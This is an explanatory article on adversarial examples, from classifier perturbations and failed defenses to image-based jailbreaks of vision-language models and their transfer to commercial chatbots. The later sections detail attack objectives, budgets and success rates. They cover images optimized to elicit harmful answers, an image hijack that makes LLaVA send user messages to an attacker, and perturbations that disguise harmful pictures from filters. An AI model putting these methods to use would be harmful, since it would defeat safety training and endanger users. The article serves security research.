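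Researchers computed one perturbation for each of six classifiers, changing each pixel value by at most 10 out of 255. They added each perturbation unchanged to 50,000 ImageNet photographs that they had not used to compute it, then tested it on the other five classifiers.

| Classifier used to compute the perturbation | Labels changed on the same classifier (%) | Labels changed on the five others (%) |
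|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7 | 42.1–71.8 |
| CaffeNet | 93.3 | 39.9–74.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0 | 45.5–50.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9 | 39.2–46.2 |
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 55.8–73.1 |
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 53.6–73.5 |

The perturbation from VGG-19 was the weakest on its own classifier but one of the two most reliable on the others. Success on a surrogate is therefore a poor guide to success elsewhere. Similar architectures helped, since the highest rates for VGG-16 and VGG-19 were on each other. (The percentages count every change of label, including changes to labels that were wrong in the first place.)

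A universal perturbation computed for GoogLeNet from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, still changed the labels of more than 30% of new photographs. Training against the attack had a limited effect. After Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F further on images with universal perturbations added, a new perturbation computed for the retrained network changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7%.

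### Predictive features that people don't notice

It is hard to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks if they are accidents of a particular network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples come from the data. Photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the label but that people don't notice or use. Training a classifier only for accuracy doesn't favor features such as ears and tails over these patterns.

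They made this precise for a task with two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the pictured object is. It is useful if it goes with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

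A non-robust feature helps a model classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class by changing the image slightly.

To test whether real classifiers use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks completely mislabeled. They slightly perturbed each picture, say of a dog, until an ordinary classifier labeled it a cat, then stored it with the label "cat". They did this for every class, always pairing it with the same wrong class. They then trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

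The new classifier got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10. A classifier that had learned from the visible shapes would have called dogs cats and done worse than chance, which is 10%. When the researchers chose the wrong labels at random, which made the visible shapes uninformative, accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy was 64.4% with the systematically wrong labels and 87.9% with the random ones. The perturbations must have contained information useful for recognizing ordinary photographs.

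The researchers also ran the reverse experiment, altering the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. A new network trained on these images without adversarial examples was considerably more robust than usual.

This theory directly explains transfer, because two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabeled pictures, which they had prepared with the classifier ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned the most from these pictures.

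### Why the cause is still disputed

None of these explanations is generally accepted, and Chiyu Zhang and colleagues call the cause an open question in their 2024 survey. Besides linearity, pockets and learned features, they list several other proposals. A network may fit its training data so closely that its decision boundary runs very near the data in some directions. Its output may change unusually fast near the boundary. It may also rely on fine, high-frequency detail that people can hardly see.

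Each proposal has met objections. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the comparison with rational numbers because they found adversarial examples along whole stretches of a line through the image, as long as the line ran in the right direction. If adversarial examples were isolated points, it would also be hard to explain why different networks fail on the same images, often with the same wrong label. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which attacks succeeded with low-frequency changes, which is evidence against the proposal about high-frequency detail.

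The linear explanation also has problems. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives a method for finding exactly where a network stops behaving linearly along a line between two images. If the linear explanation were right, an image and its fast-gradient-sign version should lie in the same linear region, but they didn't, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. Zhang and colleagues note other work in which specially trained linear classifiers resisted such attacks. These results cast doubt on how much of a deep network's vulnerability the linear explanation accounts for, though the fast gradient sign method is no less effective and the calculation with 150,528 inputs remains correct for a linear model.

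Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that their account is incomplete, citing another researcher who constructed adversarial examples that use no predictive features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the account more directly. It argues that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone, not just pass a classification test. There is also evidence that people can perceive something in adversarial images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, discusses an experiment in which people guessed the labels a computer had given to such images. Their accuracy was well above chance for most of the images.

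*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network uses overlapping patterns of activity to represent more features than it has dimensions.

Researchers also disagree about why adversarial examples transfer between models. Zhang and colleagues group the explanations by proposed cause: networks share features, weights or decision boundaries, or the sets of images that fool them merely overlap. They also cite a finding that different ImageNet classifiers don't have similar weights, which counts against one version of the linear account. An attacker should look for a surrogate trained on data like the target's if transfer depends on shared training data, but for one with similar weights or architecture if it depends on those.

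### How the defenses fared

Researchers proposed many defenses besides adversarial training. Some cleaned up the image before classifying it, some added randomness, and others tried to detect altered images. Most of the defenses that experts examined closely turned out to be ineffective.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand white-box attacks, and none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. PGD follows the gradient, so it failed to find them.

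Defenses obscured the gradient in three ways. Some used a step with no meaningful gradient, such as rounding pixel values. Some made random choices, so any single gradient was misleading. Others passed the image through so many computations that the gradient became vanishingly small or extremely large. Athalye and colleagues developed a way to recover a usable gradient in each case. They broke six of the seven defenses completely and the seventh partially.

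Athalye and colleagues measured much lower accuracy than the defenses' designers had reported. One defense resized and padded images at random. Its designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and called a more thorough one computationally impossible, but Athalye's team carried out such an attack and reduced accuracy to zero. Another defense combined a special encoding of pixel values with adversarial training. Its designers had reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the new attack reduced it to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieved alone.

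The two defenses that did not obscure their gradients were forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below what its developers had claimed. The defense by Mądry and colleagues retained 47% accuracy.

From these cases, Athalye and colleagues drew up a list of warning signs. An evaluation is suspect if:

- a one-step attack does better than one with many steps;
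- a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack;
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds less than 100% of the time;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none;
- a larger budget doesn't lead to more successes.

They also recommended that researchers testing a defense state exactly what the attacker knows and may change, and make a claim specific enough for others to check, preferably with published code. Researchers shouldn't assume that the attacker has little computing time. Above all, they should carry out an adaptive evaluation, using attacks designed after the defense is complete and with full knowledge of how it works.

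When researchers test several attacks, they should count an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack makes a model misclassify half of the images and a second makes it misclassify the other half. Each attack alone leaves accuracy at 50%, but an attacker who can use both reduces it to zero.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the proportion of new defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They broke all thirteen of the recent defenses they selected from three leading conferences, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended model. They sent their findings to the teams behind the defenses, and all agreed that the attacks worked except one team, which didn't reply.

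Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they tested, but they had chosen them to represent different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate the failure rate for all published defenses. It is still strong evidence that peer review and a section headed "adaptive attacks" were not enough to establish robustness. Many researchers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Others had given the attack a poor objective, so even a perfect search would not have found images that fooled the model.

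The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. They often targeted only the one or two components that a complicated defense depended on. But no single attack worked against every defense, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive evaluation can't be automated. They also found that many defenses that added a new idea to adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because their developers had trained them against an attack that was too weak.

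### Image classifiers in 2026

Robustness has improved slowly since 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyzed 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers. RobustBench tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. The table shows the most robust model for three of the leaderboard's tests and the best accuracy of any ordinary classifier on the same images.

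| Images and budget | Accuracy under attack (%) | Accuracy without attack (%) | Best ordinary classifier, without attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28 | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78 | 75.13 | 96.08 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12 | 78.80 | 91.0 |

On CIFAR-10 this is about 30 points better than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured with PGD at essentially the same budget. An attacker can still make the best of these models fail on about a quarter of small photographs in ten simple classes. CIFAR-100 is much harder because it has similar photographs in a hundred classes. The ImageNet result is for a budget half as large.

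Robust models also remain less accurate on ordinary images. Some of the gap in the table exists because the best ordinary classifiers have different and often stronger designs. Bunzel compared robust ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same architecture and found that the robust ones were 8.5 points less accurate on average.

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may miss later progress. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents a robustness testing tool, uses an even older reference point, taking a 2023 model with 70.69% accuracy under attack as the state of the art on CIFAR-10. Before its main tests, the tool checks for masked gradients, partly by comparing white-box and black-box results, as Athalye and colleagues recommended in 2018. Such checks can catch a familiar mistake automatically, but by Tramèr's argument they can't replace an attack designed for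 the particular defense.

The leaderboard scores also apply only to attackers who stay within the stated limit on image changes. Athalye and colleagues had already cautioned that training against small changes to every pixel gives limited protection when the size of a change is measured differently. An attacker who puts a readable word in the image isn't bound by the limit.

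## How does an image perturbation that fooled a classifier become a jailbreak?

Between June and September 2023, three research teams used image perturbations to make vision-language models produce text that their developers had trained them to avoid. The teams adapted the method from attacks on classifiers, mainly by changing the objective.

### From a wrong label to a forbidden sentence

An attacker who wants a classifier to give an image x the wrong label l looks for an altered image x′ that solves

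minimize −log p(l | x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where p(l | x′) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the label. The loss, −log p, falls to zero as this probability approaches 1. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, replaced the label with a small set of harmful sentences, y₁ to yₘ:

minimize Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | x′) subject to x′ ∈ B

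B is the set of images the attacker may use. It can contain every image within a distance ε of a chosen photograph, or every possible image.

The two formulas are more alike than they look. A language model writes a sentence one token at a time, so the probability of the sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the loss is a sum:

−log p(y | x′) = Σₜ −log p(yₜ | x′, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

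Each term is the loss of a classifier that chooses the next token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so the attacker is in effect carrying out many classification attacks with a single image. The attacker supplies the target text, so they can compute all the terms in one pass without waiting for the model to write the sentence.

Suppose a visitor wants the museum's assistant to begin its answer with four tokens that agree to reveal the treasure hunt's solution. The assistant has learned to refuse, so it might give the first token a probability of only 0.001. Once that token is in place, the other three might have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the loss is

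6.91 + 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 7.93

and the first token accounts for 87% of it. Most of what the attacker has to gain is therefore at the very start of the answer. As Carlini, Nasr and colleagues found in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), a model that begins with harmful text tends to continue with it, so an attacker can optimize for a short opening and leave the rest to the model.

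A program finds the image by working backward from the target text through the language model, the connector and the encoder to calculate how each pixel affects the loss. It then adjusts the pixels with PGD, as in an attack on a classifier, though the attacker's situation differs in several ways.

| | Attack on a classifier | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A wrong label | A sentence, or the opening of an answer |
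| Obstacle | The classifier's accuracy | Safety training |
| Intended reach | Often a single image | Many different requests |
| Visibility of the change | Should be hard to notice | Often irrelevant |

An attack on a classifier causes it to output a wrong label, which is a mistake, whereas a jailbreak elicits a forbidden sentence that the language model can already write. Safety training has made that sentence improbable, and the attack makes it probable again.

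The last row reflects the fact that someone who jailbreaks an assistant usually uploads the image themselves, so it doesn't have to look innocent to anyone else. A perturbation budget then measures how small a change is enough, but it doesn't restrict the attacker. It does restrict them if they need another person to pass the image on, or if a filter inspects it first.

### The first experiments

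Carlini and colleagues attacked the open vision-language models LLaVA, LLaMA-Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. They started from random noise, set no practical limit on how much the image could change, and optimized each image until the model produced a toxic phrase they had chosen. Every attack succeeded, but the output only had to contain the phrase to count as a success. They used the same test in their text experiments, where one success was an answer in which the model swore at the user and then said it was joking.

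Carlini and colleagues also measured the overall size of the change from the starting image to each successful one. The average was 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.51 and 3.91 for the other models. They describe LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the others, but the other models' averages are only about three to four and a half times LLaVA's.

Qi and colleagues wanted one image that would work for many requests. They optimized it on 66 sentences insulting one gender, one race and humanity as a whole. The sentences contained no instructions, and no request accompanied the image during the optimization. The approach resembles prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a task (in this case, being harmful) by optimizing its input on a few examples without changing its weights.

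The researchers then combined the image with 40 harmful requests, had MiniGPT-4 answer each one ten times, and checked the answers by hand. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers. For the last row, they replaced the image with a string of optimized text.

| Input added to the request | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
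| Ordinary photograph | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Altered image, ε = 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Altered image, ε = 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Altered image, ε = 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| Optimized image, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
| Optimized text | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

Most surprisingly, the images made the model more likely to help with disinformation and crime (middle columns), although none of the 66 sentences concerned either. The attack had weakened the model's refusals in general, beyond making it repeat insults.

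With an ordinary photograph (the first row), MiniGPT-4 already gave harmful answers to half of the requests about violence and crime, so the best altered image raised the rate by 37 percentage points, to 87%. Qi and colleagues also attacked a LLaVA model built on LLaMA-2-Chat, a language model with more thorough safety training. On 1,225 text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations, 9.2% of the model's outputs were toxic with an ordinary image, compared with 52.3% with an altered one.

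MiniGPT-4's developers had connected an image encoder to a finished language model, Vicuna, without changing Vicuna's weights. Vicuna therefore kept all the safety training it had, and the image still jailbroke the model. The forgetting that Ye and colleagues emphasize can't explain the MiniGPT-4 results.

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, generalized the objective. They chose an answer a_c for every request c in a large collection and looked for one image that produced all of them:

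minimize Σ_c −log p(a_c | x′, c)

The researchers could use the same procedure for different attacks by changing the target answers. In one attack, LLaVA had to reply to every request with the same exact sentence. In another, it had to copy the user's message into a command that would email it to the attacker. For the jailbreak, the target answers were openings that agreed to a harmful request. The researchers tested the jailbreak on 100 new requests and judged the responses by hand. They compared the images with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), then the leading method for optimizing text.

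| Input | Exact sentence (%) | Leaked message (%) | Jailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Altered image, ε = 2/255 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Altered image, ε = 4/255 | 94 | 80 | 76 |
| Altered image, ε = 8/255 | 99 | 73 | 92 |
| Altered image, ε = 16/255 | 99 | 90 | 92 |
| Altered image, ε = 32/255 | 100 | 96 | 90 |
| Optimized image, no limit | 100 | 100 | 64 |
| Optimized text (GCG) | 13.5 | 0 | 82 |

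LLaVA gave harmful answers only 4% of the time with the original image, but it did so for most requests when a perturbation changed each pixel value by at most 4 out of 255. The perturbation, rather than the presence of a picture, therefore disabled its refusals here.

Removing the limit on the perturbation reduced the jailbreak rate from about 90% to 64%. The model's robustness can't explain this drop, because an attacker with no limit could reuse an image made within a small budget. Athalye and colleagues list both the drop and the failure to reach 100% as warning signs, but in their cases the cause was usually a defense that hid the gradient. Bailey and colleagues instead suspect that the image became so effective at producing the agreeable opening that the model didn't go on to answer. A jailbreak attacker optimizes a convenient substitute for the goal, whereas an attacker targeting a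 classifier optimizes the goal almost exactly, so optimizing too far can make a jailbreak less successful. The reported rates are therefore lower bounds on what a better-designed attack could have achieved.

Bailey and colleagues also made images that imitate the effect of a written instruction. They recorded the probabilities LLaVA assigned to its answers after being told, in text, that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome, then optimized an image to produce the same probabilities without the text. Given the image, the model answered related questions as if the claim were true, naming the Tiber as the river beside the tower. On 20 such questions, its answers fitted the false claim 85% of the time when changes to the image were unlimited, 40% at a budget of 32/255 and 5% at 8/255. The smallest budget was ample for a jailbreak but far too small for this more complicated behavior.

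### Attacking through the encoder alone

These three studies all required gradients from the language model. For *Jailbreak in Pieces*, Shayegani and colleagues needed only the vision encoder, in this case CLIP. Their objective doesn't mention any output text:

minimize ‖E(x′) − h‖₂

E(x′) is the encoder's representation of the altered image, and h is the representation of something harmful, such as a picture of a weapon. The attacker starts from a harmless image or noise and changes it until the two representations nearly match. The result looks nothing like a weapon to a person, but the connector and the language model receive only the encoder's output, which is nearly the same for both pictures.

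The attacker then asks a vague question about what the image shows. The text contains nothing forbidden, and the language model takes the missing subject from the image.

Shayegani and colleagues tried four kinds of target for h: an image of the harmful words, an image of the harmful object, an image with both, and the harmful phrase itself, passed through CLIP's text encoder. In 6,400 trials on two models, the phrase almost never worked, even though CLIP had learned to match pictures with captions.

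| Target | LLaVA, harmful answers (%) | LLaMA-Adapter V2, harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase as text | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Image of the words | 84.9 | 60.4 |
| Image of the object | 84.9 | 60.8 |
| Image with both | 87.0 | 63.3 |

The reason seems to be the modality gap. CLIP puts images in one region of its vector space and texts in another, and an image pushed toward the text region is unlike anything the rest of the system has learned to interpret. Bailey and colleagues ran into the same obstacle, so they imitated the effect of a written instruction instead of its representation. LLaMA-Adapter V2 is worse than LLaVA at understanding images in general, so Shayegani and colleagues also warn against concluding that it is safer.

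In *Jailbreak in Pieces*, the perturbation disguises the harmful picture from people and filters, which is a different role from the one it had in the other studies. The attack gets past the safety training by splitting the request into a harmless question and a harmful image, which requires no perturbation. The paper therefore combines a classic adversarial example with an attack that relies on the model interpreting the picture correctly.

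### Are pixels easier to attack than words?

The usual explanation is that images are continuous and text is discrete. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, and the gradient indicates how that will affect the loss. A word can't be changed slightly in the same way, so the gradient gives only a rough idea of which replacement might help, and the attacker has to try many.

Qi and colleagues add that images give an attacker far more possible inputs than text does. By their count, a 224 by 224 pixel color image can take about 10^362,507 forms. MiniGPT-4 converts such an image into 32 vectors, and 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow only 10^128 combinations. This difference matters less than it seems to, because 10^128 is already far more than anyone could search, and an attack depends on finding the few combinations that work.

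If the explanation is right, text attacks with the same objective should take more computation, achieve less, and fail to find solutions that exist. Qi and colleagues confirmed the first two predictions. Their text attack took about 12 times as much computation as the image attack, and its loss remained higher than that of an image attack with a perturbation budget of only 16/255.

Carlini and colleagues tested the second part. They had used two existing text optimizers, ARCA and GBDA, to try to make Vicuna produce toxic phrases. ARCA succeeded in at most 8% of cases and GBDA in 1%. This could have meant that Vicuna's safety training was robust or that the optimizers were weak. To find out which, they built test problems with known solutions. They took text whose next token is nearly always the same, as "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack", and tried up to a million short sequences in front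 of it until one made GPT-2 continue with something very unusual. The optimizers then had to find a sequence with the same effect, now that one was known to exist.

ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. The problems involved no safety training, so the poor results must have come from the optimizers. The optimizers' failure against Vicuna was therefore almost no evidence that Vicuna was safe. Many designers of classifier defenses had similarly trusted their defenses too quickly after weak attacks failed.

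The image attacks by Carlini and colleagues had shown that some input vectors make a language model produce harmful text, so they conjectured that a better optimizer would find ordinary tokens that do the same. A month later, other researchers published GCG, an optimizer that searches for such tokens. In tests by Bailey and colleagues, GCG jailbroke LLaVA on 82% of requests using only text.

This result limits what the argument from continuity can explain. Images were far better than GCG at forcing an exact sentence, although the scoring was hard on GCG, since most of its outputs contained the sentence followed by a few wrong tokens. For jailbreaks, images led by eight to ten points at budgets of 8/255 and above. But GCG beat images limited to 4/255 and also images with no limit, the case Bailey and colleagues call most relevant for jailbreaks. With 100 requests per test, chance alone could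 produce a lead of almost ten points.

The comparison may also have favored the image attack. Bailey and colleagues ran GCG with 32 tokens, which they say is the number LLaVA uses for one image. But their figures imply images of 224 by 224 pixels, and the encoder they name uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 256 patches per image. LLaVA's connector doesn't merge patches, so the image attack probably controlled eight times as many vectors as the text attack.

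Qi and colleagues also got mixed results. Their text attack elicited disinformation more often than the adversarial image with the smallest perturbation budget, 68.9% to 58.9%, and did nearly as well on identity attacks. On violence and crime, however, it elicited harmful output less than half as often as an ordinary photograph did. Qi and colleagues noted that no theory guarantees the advantage of images and that better text optimizers might reduce it.

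Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, provide more evidence that image and text attacks share a target. They optimized images that work across many requests, then used the image attack to construct text jailbreaks for language models. They report that this was more efficient than the best text methods of the time. Apparently, an attacker can search among continuous inputs, where searching is easy, and convert the result into words.

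Image attacks came first, and in 2023 they took less compute and were more precise than text attacks, because pixel values are continuous. Safety training also failed against text attacks once attackers had a good enough optimizer, so continuity doesn't explain why that training fails.

### How the surveys describe these attacks

Ye and colleagues present the argument from continuity in wording close to that of Qi and colleagues, including the "weak link" and the growing burden on defenders, but they leave out the caveat about better text optimizers. Their table of 14 white-box attacks also omits the study by Carlini and colleagues, which tested the argument most directly.

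Ye and colleagues also misdescribe the objective of Qi and colleagues. They write that the attacker minimizes the log-probability of a "target class", but the targets are sentences, not classes, and minimizing their log-probability would make the harmful sentences less likely. The formula they print is correct because it includes the minus sign. The error seems to come from the classifier literature, as does their remark that the goal is to make the model "misclassify or generate undesired outputs". In the same passage, they say that Bailey and colleagues train "hijacking models", but Bailey and colleagues optimized images and left the model unchanged.

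*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) is more explicit about the history, stating that attackers adapted existing methods from computer vision. The review mainly concerns text and sorts jailbreaks by the weakness they exploit: harmful requests may fall outside what safety training covered, the aim of being helpful may conflict with the aim of being harmless, or the model may be sensitive to small perturbations. It usefully separates images with optimized perturbations, which it places in the last group, from readable images, which it places in the first.

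The surveys' details are less reliable. They say that a larger budget makes a jailbreak easier, but in the results of Qi and colleagues, success rates fell in two of the four categories when the budget rose from 32/255 to 64/255, and the jailbreaks by Bailey and colleagues succeeded less often with no limit than with any but the smallest budgets. The surveys also say that attackers must keep the change imperceptible, but a user attacking a chatbot has no need to do so. The algorithm they print lacks the projection step that would enforce such a limit, and it uses ε for the loss at which the program stops, not for the budget.

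*Jailbreak in Pieces* perturbs harmless images to make them more similar to harmful ones, as measured by the encoder, while they still look harmless to people. Peláez-González and colleagues describe the opposite, writing that the attackers reduce the images' similarity to harmful ones to avoid filters. Their review, like Ye and colleagues' table, also omits the 2023 study by Carlini and colleagues.

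Jain and colleagues give a formula for a jailbreak in which the attacker maximizes the probability of harmful content within a budget. None of the early studies computed this probability. Calculating it directly would require considering every possible harmful answer. Carlini and colleagues discuss this difficulty and use the opening of a harmful answer as a substitute. This substitute went wrong when Bailey and colleagues removed the limit on the image. The formula also always includes a budget, but all three teams ran attacks without an effective one.

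Jain and colleagues classify the attack by Qi and colleagues as a "composite" jailbreak, in which the image and the text may each look harmless and only the combination is harmful. That definition fits *Jailbreak in Pieces*, which the survey lists under integrity attacks. In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, the text was openly harmful and the image added nothing to its meaning. Their attack would have fitted better under the survey's universal triggers, which are reusable inputs that work across many requests. Daizong Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by using a subgroup called jailbreaks by adversarial perturbation, which covers both the old technique and the new goal.

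Jain and colleagues explain these attacks by arguing that encoders inherit the weaknesses of classifiers. This explanation fits *Jailbreak in Pieces* well, because its attack fooled only the encoder. It fits the other attacks less well, because they optimized the language model's own output, and the encoder was only part of the route from the pixels to that output. GCG succeeded without any image, which suggests that the language model would have been vulnerable even behind a perfectly robust encoder.

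## Do adversarial images made on one model work on another?

Adversarial examples often transfer between classifiers. If they also transfer between multimodal models, an attacker could prepare a jailbreak image on an open model and use it against a commercial model whose weights are secret. Transfer is also a good test of how far the older results on classifiers apply to multimodal models.

Images altered to make a model misdescribe them transfer well, even to commercial models from 2026. For example, an altered photograph of a teapot might make a museum's assistant describe a violin. Images optimized to jailbreak a model, such as by making the assistant reveal the solution to the museum's treasure hunt, mostly don't transfer. The main exceptions combine the image with changes to the text.

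### Making a model misdescribe an image

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, tried to make open models misdescribe images. They chose a false caption, generated an image from it, and altered the original photograph until a surrogate encoder represented the two images similarly. The surrogates were public models such as CLIP and BLIP. *Jailbreak in Pieces* uses the same kind of objective with a harmful target.

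The researchers then asked each target model what the photograph showed and measured how similar its answer was to the false caption. The scores below are these similarities, not success rates. Even answers about unaltered photographs scored about 0.4.

| Target model | Unaltered image | Transfer only | Transfer and queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
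| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.614 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.542 |

Transfer worked well on UniDiffuser and hardly at all on Img2Prompt and LLaVA. BLIP's high score is weaker evidence of transfer because BLIP was also one of the surrogates. For the last column, the attacker also submitted many slightly different images to the target and used the target's answers to estimate a gradient, so those results don't measure transfer alone.

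Zhao, Pang and colleagues also tried matching the photograph to the caption instead of to a drawing of it. This produced much higher scores on the surrogates but lower scores on all six target models. Success on a surrogate poorly predicted success on other models, as it did with universal perturbations for classifiers.

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested commercial chatbots in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* They altered 100 photographs by at most 16/255 per pixel value, asked Bard to describe them, and counted only mistakes about the main object. In one case, Bard mistook a panda's face for a woman's.

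Dong and colleagues compared two objectives. The first pushed the photograph's representation in three vision encoders as far as possible from the original, and it misled Bard in 22% of cases. The second made three open vision-language models more likely to output a particular false description, and it misled Bard in 10%. They suggest that the first transferred better because vision encoders resemble one another more than language models do, especially as commercial language models are usually much larger than open ones. The second objective is essentially the one used to make jailbreak images, except that its target sentence is harmless, so its weaker transfer was an early sign that jailbreak images might also transfer poorly.

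The photographs from the first attack also misled GPT-4V in 45% of cases, Bing Chat in 26% and ERNIE Bot in 86%. Bing Chat rejected another 30% because it detected the noise. Using more surrogates seemed to help. In a test on 20 of the photographs, the attack succeeded against Bard on at most one photograph when it used one encoder, and on four when it used three.

By 2025, success rates were much higher. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, noticed that failed perturbations looked like evenly spread noise, and that commercial models often described them vaguely, with words such as "blurry". Their method, M-Attack, concentrates on reproducing details of the target picture. With three versions of CLIP as surrogates, it succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Here too, the variant with the greatest similarity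 on the surrogates transferred worst.

OpenAI's newer models resist M-Attack better than its older ones, but an improved version of the attack has closed part of the gap. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, report that the original method succeeded 40% of the time on both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and 85% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5. They found that gradients from consecutive steps of the attack were almost unrelated, so much of the computation canceled out. When they averaged the gradients over many views of the image, the success rates rose to 60%, 61% and 97% respectively.

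In all these studies, the attackers relied on the image alone and didn't disguise or reword a request. The perturbations were fairly large, however. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) reports that most transfer attacks use budgets between 8/255 and 16/255.

Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar show that much smaller changes are enough for an attacker who has the model's weights. They counted an attack as successful only if the model named the false object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the real one was. On Qwen3-VL, the attack succeeded on 38% of images with pixel changes of up to 4/255, and on 36% of videos with changes of 1/255, the smallest possible. They chose not to require the images to work on any other model, so these results don't show that such small changes would fool a commercial system.

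Transfer also varies with the pair of models. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) tested transfer between two versions of CLIP and two other models that match images with text. Success rates differed widely from pair to pair, and good transfer from one model to another didn't guarantee good transfer in the opposite direction.

### The failure to transfer jailbreaks

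Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, had good reasons to expect jailbreak images to transfer. Optimized images could already jailbreak open models, adversarial examples transferred between classifiers, and text jailbreaks made with GCG transferred from open language models to commercial ones.

The researchers tested more than 40 open vision-language models, including 18 they had built. Most came from Prismatic, a family of models that combine different encoders and language models, so the researchers could compare models that shared one component and differed in another. For each attack, they optimized one image to make harmful answers to a set of requests more likely, then tried it with new requests. Claude 3 Opus rated whether the answers were both harmful and useful to someone with bad intentions,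 so an image that only made a model produce nonsense didn't count as a jailbreak.

The researchers attacked 30 models individually. Each image jailbroke the model it was optimized on, usually within 500 steps, but had little or no effect on any other. This was true even when the other model shared an encoder or a language model with the attacked one, and regardless of safety training.

Optimizing an image against several models at once didn't help it transfer either, although this often works with classifiers. The researchers optimized one image for each of three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Jailbreaking eight models together took about as many steps as jailbreaking one.

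Schaeffer and colleagues tested nearly identical models to find out when transfer does occur. The scores in the table are Claude's ratings of how harmful and useful the answers were. The attacked model scored about 87.5%.

| How the target differed from the attacked model | Score before the attack (%) | Score with the image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same starting weights, additional training data | about 15 | 40–60 |
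| Same model, trained for three passes through the data instead of one | about 30 | about 40 |
| Same starting weights, but with the connector trained first on its own | – | no transfer |

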